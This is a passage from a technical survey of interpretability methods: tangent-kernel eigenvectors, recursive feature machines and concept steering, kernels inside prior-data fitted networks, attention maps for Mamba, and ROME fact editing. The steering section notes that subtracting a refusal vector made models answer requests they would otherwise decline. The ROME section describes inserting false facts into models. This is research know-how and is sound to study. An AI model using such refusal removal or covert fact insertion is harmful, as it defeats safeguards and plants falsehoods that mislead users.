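Let J be the table of gradients, with one row for each input and output, so that K = JJᵀ. For a model with 100 million weights, 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, J would take up 40,000 gigabytes. *Lanczos iteration* avoids storing J because it needs only the products of K with a series of vectors, which it uses to approximate the top eigenvectors. For each vector v, Kv = J(Jᵀv). Backpropagation computes Jᵀv, a weighted sum of gradients, and a second pass computes how the outputs change when the weights move in that direction. Lin uses 2k products to find the top k eigenvectors.

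Language models need one more step because they have an output for every token in their vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google, has 262,144 outputs, so with 1,024 texts K would have about 268 million rows. But the model computes all these outputs by applying a fixed matrix U to the 640 numbers in its last hidden layer. Lin therefore runs the iteration on a matrix with 655,360 rows, built from the gradients of those 640 numbers and adjusted by UᵀU. This smaller matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K, and U converts its eigenvectors into those of K.

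Few eigenvectors may be enough even for larger datasets. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) found that the kernel for a single class has far fewer important directions than the class has examples. For one class, images of a fish called a tench, 32 directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

### Two networks that add

Lin's first network has one hidden layer of 512 squaring units and learns addition modulo 29 from 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It shows *grokking*, which means it reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs first and only later, quite suddenly, on the rest. The margin theory and earlier studies of the weights both indicate that such a network uses Fourier features.

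The kernel's eigenvalues drop sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. Waves in a single quantity, such as the first number a, form a family of 28, because there are 14 frequencies with a sine and a cosine each. Each block of 56 eigenvectors is therefore the right size for two families. To measure the match, Lin adds up the squared dot products between a block's eigenvectors and a family's waves, all scaled to length 1. A score of 28 means the block contains the whole family. The first block scored 27.54 for waves in a and also matched waves in b. The second scored 26.53 for waves in the sum a + b and also matched waves in the difference a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 28·56/841 ≈ 1.86 expected by chance.

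The 28 waves in a can be combined into any function of a whose average is zero, so a high score shows only that the eigenvectors depend on a alone, b alone, the sum alone or the difference alone. The evidence that the network represents these quantities by waves comes from its weights.

The first block is also present before training. Each input encodes its two numbers as one-hot vectors, so the dot product of two inputs, h · h′, counts the numbers they share in the same position. This dot product is a factor in the first layer's kernel whatever the weights are. With random weights, the kernel is therefore nearly unchanged when all the numbers shift around the clock, and the eigenvectors of any such kernel can be chosen to be waves. Since the first block reflects how people encoded the data and designed the network, only the second block is evidence of learning. The second block's match with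 waves in the sum starts small, rises fastest as test accuracy begins to improve, and levels off around the end of that transition. Lin suggests that similar measurements could show when a model acquires a particular feature.

The second network is a one-layer transformer, which learns only a few frequencies. In the run that Lin analyses in detail, it learned frequencies 1 and 12. Two frequencies give four waves, so a perfect score is 4, and for this network a high score does identify particular waves. Lin took the top five eigenvectors for each layer, rather than four, because a constant pattern is mixed in with the waves.

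| Layer | Best-matching waves | Score out of 4 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values and output | a and b | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Feedforward input | a and b | 3.89 | 0.14 |
| Feedforward output | a and b | 3.90 | 0.14 |
| Final output matrix | a + b | 3.97 | 0.14 |

The next four eigenvectors of the feedforward output layer matched waves in the sum, with a score of 3.94.

The results were less clear for four other random seeds. Most scores were more than half of the maximum, but two were only 43% and 38%. The weakest matches were mostly in networks that still made mistakes on test pairs when training stopped, so incomplete training may explain some of the difference. The analyst also had to know how many frequencies a network had learned before deciding how many eigenvectors to take.

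In a one-layer transformer, only a fixed matrix follows the last two layers in the table, so the factor g · g′ in Lin's formulas is the same for every pair of inputs, and only h · h′ varies. The eigenvectors for these layers are those that *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, would find in the activations if their mean were not subtracted. The high scores for these layers therefore do not show that gradients add anything to the activations.

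### Grammar in a language model

Most of the layers that Lin studies in Gemma have many layers after them, so the gradients differ from text to text and the kernel no longer compares only activations. Lin collected 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and divided them equally among eight parts of speech, according to the next word. Lin kept only passages where the model's predicted word had the same part of speech as the actual one. Software also labelled six finer properties of the predicted word, such as past tense.

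For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the feedforward output matrix and, as a baseline, the top 25 principal components of the layer's activations. Lin used half the passages to choose the best candidate for each grammatical feature and the other half to test it. The score is the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

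| Feature of the next word | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Infinitive | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner (*the*, *my*) | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Average of all 14 features | 0.888 | 0.854 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person. In three further random draws of the passages, it did better in 36 of 41 comparisons. Some eigenvectors are also easy to interpret without labels. Nearly all of the 20 passages that rank highest on one of them end in phrases such as "started to" or "didn't want to", where an infinitive comes next.

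The advantage is consistent but modest. All the labels describe the word the model is about to predict, and a kernel built from the gradients of those predictions should be good at finding such features. It might do worse on features that describe something mentioned earlier in the story. The kernel also uses the hidden activations inside the feedforward layer, which the baseline did not include, so part of the advantage may come from those activations and not from the gradients. Picking the best of 450 candidates required labels. Gemma-3-270M is also tiny by current standards, as Lin acknowledges, and children's stories are unusually simple text.

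*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) reports a similar alignment in networks fitted to data about the inside of the proton. The kernel's top eigenvectors had little overlap with directions that affect no measurable quantity.

#### Alignment and use

Lin stresses that all three experiments are correlational. An eigenvector can match a grammatical feature even if the model does not use that feature, and Lin did not test whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

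A small change of the weights in the direction Jᵀψ changes the outputs by JJᵀψ, which equals λψ. The outputs change in the eigenvector's pattern whether or not the network uses that pattern as a feature, so this obvious intervention cannot show whether it does. A better test would remove the feature from a layer's activations and check whether this harms predictions of the matching words more than removing a random direction does. Nobody has reported such a test for these eigenvectors, but researchers have intervened on features found with two other kernel methods.

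### Kernel machines that learn features

The tangent kernel uses derivatives with respect to the weights. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) uses derivatives with respect to the input:

G = average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ over the training inputs

The top eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product (AGOP), written G, are the input directions that affect a predictor's output most. For a linear predictor w · x, the gradient is w everywhere, so G = wwᵀ and the top eigenvector points along w. The AGOP is defined for any differentiable predictor, including a kernel machine.

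Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues used this in 2024 to build the *recursive feature machine* (RFM), a kernel machine that learns its own features. It puts a matrix M into the kernel, for example

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L)

where L sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Starting from the identity matrix, it fits a kernel machine to the data, computes that machine's AGOP, makes the AGOP or a power of it the new M, and repeats.

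Suppose the first machine's gradient is (2, ½) at half the training points and (2, −½) at the others. The AGOP is [4, 0; 0, ¼], and its square root is [2, 0; 0, ½]. In the next round, a step along the first coordinate adds four times as much to the squared distance as an equal step along the second. The new machine therefore relies more on the first coordinate, and further rounds can increase this reliance.

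In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61. The machine in each round fitted the training pairs perfectly, but the first, which had an ordinary fixed kernel, got almost none of the test pairs right. Test accuracy and test loss changed little for about eight rounds, and then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. A kernel machine can therefore grok without a neural network or gradient descent. Since the training error was zero throughout, only the change in M can account for the improvement.

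The matrix M had been changing steadily during those early rounds. The entries of M that connect the first number to the second came to depend only on the difference between the two numbers, or only on their sum, modulo 61. Both kinds of matrix are called *circulant*, though strictly the term covers only those that depend on the difference, and the Fourier transform reduces them to one number per frequency. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features can carry out the same Fourier algorithm that researchers attribute to neural networks. This existence result assumes training on every pair and a separate matrix for each possible answer, whereas the RFM uses one matrix for all answers and learns from part of the table.

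Neural networks trained on the same tasks had similar features. For addition, the matrix W₁ᵀW₁, computed from a network's first-layer weights, had a correlation of 0.955 with the square root of the network's own AGOP. The correlation was at least 0.92 for the other three operations.

To test whether these features matter, Mallinar and colleagues built them into the inputs by applying a random circulant matrix, then trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. It did better than the RFMs that had to learn the structure. Neural networks also learned much faster on the transformed inputs. With 17.5% of the pairs, they reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes, but did not reach it within 3,000 passes on the original inputs. This is good evidence that circulant features make the task easy. It does not establish that an already trained network depends on them, because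 the experimenters changed only the inputs to new models.

The *Neural Feature Ansatz* is the wider claim that networks learn features through the AGOP. Under this ansatz, WᵀW in each layer is proportional to a power of the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), including Belkin, who helped propose the ansatz, call it an educated guess without a theoretical basis. They derive an alternative from the conditions that hold when training has converged. The alternative matches the learned features more closely, and they use it to explain why the ansatz works in most cases.

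### Finding and steering concepts

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use RFMs to look for concepts in language models. They train an RFM to distinguish a layer's activations on prompts that involve a concept from its activations on prompts that do not. The top eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP is the *concept vector*. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations as it generates text should strengthen the concept, and subtracting one should weaken it.

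According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers used 100 prompts of each kind for "conspiracy theorist". With the vector added, a model explained a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. The published study covers 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fondness for particular cities. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* adds that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 examples. The team could test only models with downloadable weights.

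The RFM serves here as a probe of a language model's activations, so it should be compared with simpler probes. None of this assumes that the language model is itself a kernel machine. Using the best single layer in each of three models, RFMs detected harmful requests better than linear regression, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.74 to 0.85 against 0.67 to 0.78. On toxic chat messages, linear regression did better in all three models. Among five steering methods, RFMs were the best at making models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and PCA produced no valid translations. All five methods did about equally well at translation between human languages.

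Steering goes further than Lin's comparisons because it intervenes on the model, showing that moving the activations in a certain direction changes the output as expected. But the model may rely on other directions when nobody is steering it. Subtracting a vector is a somewhat closer test of what the model ordinarily uses. When the researchers subtracted the vector for refusal, models answered requests they would otherwise have declined. Subtraction can, however, push activations far past their normal range, which is different from removing a feature.

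Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that vectors trained for detection also work for steering. For example, English is trivial to tell from Chinese, but steering along the direction that best separates the two languages need not turn English into Chinese. They leave the reason as an open question.

Success also depends heavily on details that have little to do with kernels, such as which token the activations are taken from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested the 512 concepts on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, and the earlier study had used the activations at one of them. With that token, steering worked for 49.3% of the concepts but only about 10% of the fears. Using a different formatting token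 raised the success rate for fears to 74.5% but lowered it for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, in each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction evoking the concept. This raised the overall figure to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, since the same instruction affects some prompts much more than others. The full method steered about 95% of the concepts. Linear regression, logistic regression, PCA and differences between average activations were similarly sensitive to the choice of token. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, and comparisons between extraction methods may be uninformative unless each uses a suitable token.

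Other researchers have used RFMs to steer models. *ExpertSteer* (2025) uses vectors from one model, such as a medical one, to steer another. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes RFMs among several ways to extract a steering vector.

### Reading a kernel out of a transformer

A *prior-data fitted network* is a transformer trained on a vast number of artificial datasets. Given examples from a new dataset in its context, it predicts further values in a single pass, without further training. TabPFN, a well-known example, works on tables of data. A Gaussian process makes the same kind of prediction using an explicit kernel, which anyone can inspect. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ask in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* whether the transformer has learned something equivalent to such a kernel.

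They consider *stationary* kernels, which depend only on the distance τ between two inputs. By Bochner's theorem, specifying such a kernel is equivalent to specifying how much of each frequency it contains. A peak at frequency μ with width σ gives the kernel

k(τ) = exp(−2π²σ²τ²) cos(2πμτ)

For μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, inputs half a unit apart have a similarity of about 0.95, and inputs a quarter of a unit apart have a similarity of about −0.99. These values suit a signal that repeats twice per unit. A network that predicts such a signal needs some information about its frequency.

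In all seven networks that Sharma and colleagues studied, a linear probe recovered the frequency from the activations almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.95). One of these networks was trained only on decision trees, whose outputs are flat steps with no waves. The linear probe's R² fell to 0.09 when this network had random weights. A nonlinear probe reached 0.99 on another untrained network, so a high score from a powerful probe is weak evidence that a network has learned the frequency.

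The researchers then gave a network two signals with different frequencies and replaced some of its activations for signal A with those for signal B. They scored the effect from 0, if the prediction for A did not change, to 1, if it became the prediction for B. In a network trained on wave-like data, replacing the whole representation at any layer after the first gave an effect of 0.999. In a network trained on decision trees, replacing only the 16 of 192 directions that correlated most with frequency gave an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 least correlated.

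The comparison with random directions makes this a stronger test than steering alone, because it rules out the possibility that changing any set of that many directions would have the same effect. The test also swaps activations that the network itself produced, so it stays closer to normal operation than adding an arbitrary multiple of a vector. On real datasets, where no frequency is known, 64 of TabPFN's 192 directions accounted for 85% to 95% of the achievable effect in seven of eight pairs. This result shows which directions the examples act through, but not what those directions represent.

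To obtain an actual kernel, Sharma and colleagues trained a decoder that converts a network's activations into a set of frequency peaks and then into k(τ). They did this for one network, which had learned from data generated by kernels of this form. On one family of functions, decoding from an untrained copy of the network raised the kernel's error from 0.006 to 0.519, so the decoder depends on what the network learned. But the same decoder design, trained on the raw data, did equally well when its training succeeded. An accurate decoded kernel therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to specify the kernel, but not that the network computes with it.

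A Gaussian process with the decoded kernel had errors comparable to those of methods that fit a new kernel to each dataset, and it was about 200 times faster. Across the five families of functions tested, its error ranged from slightly above the network's own to almost three times as high, so the network must use some information that the kernel leaves out.

The interventions support the claim that the network uses frequency, but they do not test the decoded kernel itself. One could test it by changing the frequency directions, decoding a new kernel from the altered activations, and checking whether the network's new predictions match those of a Gaussian process with that kernel.

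## Carrying attention maps and memory editing to other layers

If two kinds of layer compute the same function, a tool built for one may also work on the other. Researchers have used this idea to derive attention maps, which people use to see what a transformer's prediction draws on, for state-space layers that have no explicit attention. They have also treated a transformer's feedforward layer as a linear associative memory, which gave them a formula for rewriting single facts. Both tools are useful, but their success is weaker evidence than it seems that state-space layers work like attention or that feedforward layers work like associative memories.

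### Unrolling a state-space layer

Mamba, the state-space design used in some of the hybrid language models discussed earlier, represents each token by many numbers, called channels. Each channel has a state h, a short list of numbers that the layer updates as it reads:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's input at token t and yₜ is its output. Aₜ determines how much of the old state remains, Bₜ determines how strongly the new input enters, and Cₜ determines how the layer computes its output from the state. Older state-space layers keep these three fixed, but Mamba computes them from the tokens.

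Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from a state of zero and substitute each update into the next. For the third token, this gives

y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, so the layer is equivalent to multiplying the inputs by a matrix of weights. The matrix is lower triangular because no output depends on later inputs. Suppose the state is a single number, with A₂ = 0.5, A₃ = 0.8, B = (1, 2, 1) and C = (1, 1, 2).

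| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2 |

For the inputs 5, 1 and −1, the last row gives 4 + 3.2 − 2 = 5.2. The recurrence gives the same answer, since the state goes from 5 to 4.5 to 2.6, and C₃ doubles it. The A terms add decay. If every A were 1, each weight would be the dot product of Cᵢ and Bⱼ, which is linear attention without normalisation.

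This identity is exact for any weights, so Ali and colleagues call the matrix hidden attention and treat it like a transformer's attention map. A channel whose state has N numbers gives N matrices, which add up to the channel's map. The smallest Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads. With N = 16, each Vision Mamba layer has 6,144 matrices, compared with the transformer's 3, in line with the researchers' estimate of a difference of three orders of magnitude. Adding up the matrices within each channel still leaves 384 maps, which is too many to inspect by eye, so the tools average over channels.

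### Attribution tools for Mamba

Ali and colleagues adapted to Mamba three methods that use attention maps to show which parts of the input mattered for a prediction. Raw attention averages the maps of all layers. *Attention rollout* adds the identity matrix to each layer's map and multiplies the results across layers. The identity matrix represents the skip connection, which carries a token past the layer unchanged. The third method, which Chefer and colleagues developed for transformers, also uses gradients to find which parts of the input supported a particular class. The Mamba version takes these gradients at the output of the whole block and combines them with the hidden attention maps.

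The researchers tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by blacking out 10% to 90% of the pixels and averaging the classifier's accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and slowly when the least relevant are. They also measured how well each map's highlighted area overlapped with the object.

| Method | Most relevant first: Mamba | Transformer | Least relevant first: Mamba | Transformer | Overlap: Mamba | Transformer |
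|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 45.1 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 47.9 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 | 54.2 | 60.6 |

Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to judge which model is more explainable. For two of the three methods, Mamba's accuracy is lower in both removal tests, which may only mean that black patches disrupt it more. Comparing the gap between the two tests partly corrects for this. The gap is about 23 points for both models with rollout, but with gradient-based attribution it is 23 points for Mamba and 33 for the transformer. The simpler tools therefore transferred well to Mamba, but gradient-based attribution, the best tool for the transformer, lost much of its advantage.

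Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) also used these maps in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*. They took a program that scores how well two proteins fit together and replaced its transformer with Vision Mamba. The transformer's attention maps had shown which surface features mattered, and hidden attention let them still see this with Mamba.

### Convolution, gates and nonlinearities

The matrix describes only the recurrence at the centre of a Mamba block. Before the recurrence, the block applies a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, so the input labelled "token 2" already contains some of token 1. It then applies the nonlinear function SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the recurrence, the block multiplies the result by a *gate*, a number computed from the same token. If the gate is close to zero, a large weight in the matrix has almost no effect.

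The weights also depend on the input. Changing token 2 would change A₂ and therefore the weight on token 1, so the matrix for one text does not predict what the layer would do with another. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) addresses part of the problem by including most of the block's other components in the matrix. The resulting maps outperformed the earlier ones, and the method also covers other recurrent designs.

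Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, took a different route. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backward, so that the total stays the same. For a linear function without a constant term, it is enough to multiply each input by its gradient. The researchers found that this simple rule fails to preserve the total at three points in Mamba, and they repaired each one:

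- The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For y = x·x at x = 3, the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6·3 = 18. Treating half the product as a constant restores the total of 9.
- SiLU multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that also depends on x. The method treats that factor as a constant.
- In the recurrence, it treats A, B and C as constants.

With A, B and C held constant, the gradients of y₃ in the example are the last row of the matrix. The three inputs receive relevances of 4, 3.2 and −2, which add up to the output of 5.2. MambaLRP uses the same weights as hidden attention, but multiplies them by the inputs and propagates the result through the rest of the block.

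On ImageNet, the researchers removed image regions in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for the gradient-based method of Ali and colleagues and −0.02 for gradient times input. Its score fell to 0.14 without the rule for the recurrence, but only to 4.02 without the gate rule and 4.62 without the SiLU rule. Holding the recurrence's weights fixed, as the hidden attention matrix does, is evidently a good way to explain single predictions. The maps can also reveal mistakes, as when MambaLRP showed that a Chinese watermark had influenced the classification of a photograph.

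### Inherited weaknesses of attention maps

The debate over whether attention explains anything predates Mamba. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights in text classifiers with gradients and with the effects of deleting words. The weights often did not correlate strongly with either measure, and very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this does not make attention useless as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, which differ from transformers.

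Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that hidden attention inherits these limitations, and the three-token example supports them. Token 1 has the smallest weight in the last row, 0.8, but contributes the most to the output, 4 out of 5.2. Token 3 has a weight of 2 but lowers the output. A map of the weights alone would rank the tokens incorrectly and omit the sign of token 3's contribution. The attention weights over training data had a similar problem when Irie and colleagues left out the error signals. In deeper layers, each position also holds information from many tokens, so a large weight on a position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there mattered.

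The objection that other weights would give the same prediction needs restating for Mamba. An experimenter can replace one attention weight in a transformer with any number, but the weights in a Mamba layer share factors, so changing A₃, for instance, changes the weights on tokens 1 and 2 together. A Mamba layer could therefore never produce many of the alternative matrices one could write down, and we would learn little about the layer from finding that they give the same output.

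### Comparison with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation maps with recordings of where people looked. The viewers were 25 people without bird expertise looking at bird photographs, one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays, and 20 people looking at faces. The maps came from MambaLRP for Vision Mamba, from a relevance method for a vision transformer, and from several methods, including Score-CAM, for the convolutional network ResNet-50.

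The table shows the average correlation between the model's map and gaze. The last column shows the Jensen-Shannon similarity for the X-rays. This similarity is 1 when two maps spread their weight identically and 0 when they do not overlap.

| Model | Birds | Faces | X-rays | X-rays: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Score-CAM) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
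| Vision Mamba | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.82 |

Stefani and colleagues conclude from the X-ray scores that Mamba's map covers the right region but has the wrong intensities within it. A nearly flat map could produce the same pattern of scores. If gaze divides 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four regions, a map that gives each region about 25 percent has a similarity of about 0.96, however its small variations correlate with gaze. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate of the three models on the X-rays, at 64%, compared with 79% for ResNet-50 and 81% for the transformer. The high similarity is therefore poor evidence that it had learned to read X-rays as a radiologist does.

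Vision Mamba classified birds and faces about as accurately as ResNet-50, but its maps looked nothing like human gaze. The model may use details that people ignore, or MambaLRP, the method used to produce its maps, may describe the model badly. The comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities because each architecture had its own explanation method. Stefani and colleagues do not treat resemblance to human gaze as a sign of a better model. Testing faithfulness still requires altering the regions that the map highlights and checking whether the prediction changes.

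### Feedforward layers as memories of facts

A transformer's feedforward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the resulting hidden activations by a second matrix. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these layers act as key-value memories, in which each hidden neuron detects a pattern in the input (the key) and adds its own vector (the value) to the output.

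*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix as a linear associative memory like Kohonen's. Its keys are vectors of hidden activations, and its values are the layer's outputs. On this view, the name "Space Needle" produces a key, and the matrix returns a value from which later layers can extract the building's location, Seattle.

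The first step was to look for the layers involved using *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times. The first run uses the normal prompt. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually spoils the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores some of the activations from the first run. If the correct answer becomes more likely again, those activations carried information about it.

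For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the feedforward outputs of about ten neighbouring middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle feedforward layers recall facts about a subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

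### The rank-one edit

To change a fact, one needs a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v for the subject's key k and changes the other stored pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖W′kᵢ − vᵢ‖² subject to W′k = v

Let C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ, as in the regression view of memory. The method of Lagrange multipliers subtracts Λ · (W′k − v) from the quantity to be minimised, where Λ is an unknown vector. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

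W′C = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ + Λkᵀ

If the old matrix W was already the least-squares solution, it satisfies WC = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change is a single outer product, so the method is called *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME). It resembles a delta-rule write, with C⁻¹ correcting for overlap between keys.

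The memory (5, −2.5) from the discussion of linear attention returns 5 for the key (1, 0) and 1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). If the second value should be 3, the C computed in that discussion gives C⁻¹k = (0, 1.25) and Λ = 2, so the new memory is (5, 0). It returns 3 for the second key and still returns 5 for the first. A plain delta-rule write would give (6.2, −0.9), which also returns 3 for the second key but changes the first answer to 6.2.

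The keys stored in a language model's layer aren't known, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text. They compute k by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts. Before using the formula to store v, they find it by running gradient descent on the layer's output until the model outputs the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's description of what kind of thing the subject is.

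### How well ROME rewrites facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements into models, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows results for 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer, for the edited prompt and for rewordings of it. The last column shows how often it still preferred the old answer for similar subjects, where that answer remains correct.

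| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a network trained to produce edits) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The other methods either failed on many rewordings or changed the answers for similar subjects. After ROME's edit, the model generated new sentences that described Curie as a physician. It still wrongly gave astronomy as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for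 Seattle's iconic landmark.

Meng and colleagues took these results as support for their account of where and how the model stores facts. ROME's edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. But ROME's formula can be derived without that account. Suppose we assume nothing about what W stores and look for the W′ that produces v for the input k while changing the layer's outputs on typical inputs as little as possible. That means minimising Σᵢ ‖(W′ − W)kᵢ‖² under the same constraint, which gives the same W′. The edit should therefore be precise in any linear layer whose output can influence the answer, whether or not that layer held the original fact.

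### Locating a fact and editing it

If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. Tracing located many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made. The researchers edited each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

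At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always works, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But the result also held for rewordings and similar subjects, in GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods.

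Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that seemed more likely to depend on where the fact is stored, such as erasing it or making the model more certain of it. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It was most useful for a task designed to imitate tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

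They suggest that each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. It also undermines the inference that a fact is stored where editing succeeds, because a successful edit at a layer shows that the model can read a new fact from there, not that the old one was there. Tracing still picked out the subject's last token, where edits do work best on average, and it shows where activations carry information about a fact during a normal run.

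Engineers can use an editing method without relying on the explanation behind it. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, runs ROME at a software toolkit's default layer and skips causal tracing.

### Repeated edits and other architectures

ROME was designed to change one fact at a time, and the same algebra shows why repeated edits can interfere with each other. After the edit above, the memory (5, 0) returns 5 and 3 for its two keys. Storing the value 2 under a third key, (0, 1), with the same C changes the memory to about (4.29, 2). The third key now returns 2, but the first returns 4.29 instead of 5, and the second returns 4.18 instead of the 3 stored by the previous edit. This happens because a two-dimensional memory cannot store arbitrary values for three keys. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so one edit should do far less damage, but C is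 computed from ordinary text and does not specifically protect facts that earlier edits inserted. Meng and colleagues developed a separate method, MEMIT, which makes many edits at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

An edit also leaves a trace in the weights, because every row of the matrix it adds is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer. The altered matrix can also help identify the kind of fact that changed, such as a person's profession or a building's location.

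ROME's derivation requires only a linear map, so the method can also be applied outside transformers. A Mamba block combines its recurrence and feedforward computation, so it has no separate feedforward layer to edit, but it contains several linear layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a number of these and measures how well the edits work at each. As in GPT-J, a successful edit would show that later computation can use a fact written into that layer. Testing whether the model normally uses facts from that layer would require removing the layer's existing contribution for one subject and checking that the model loses facts about that subject but not about others.
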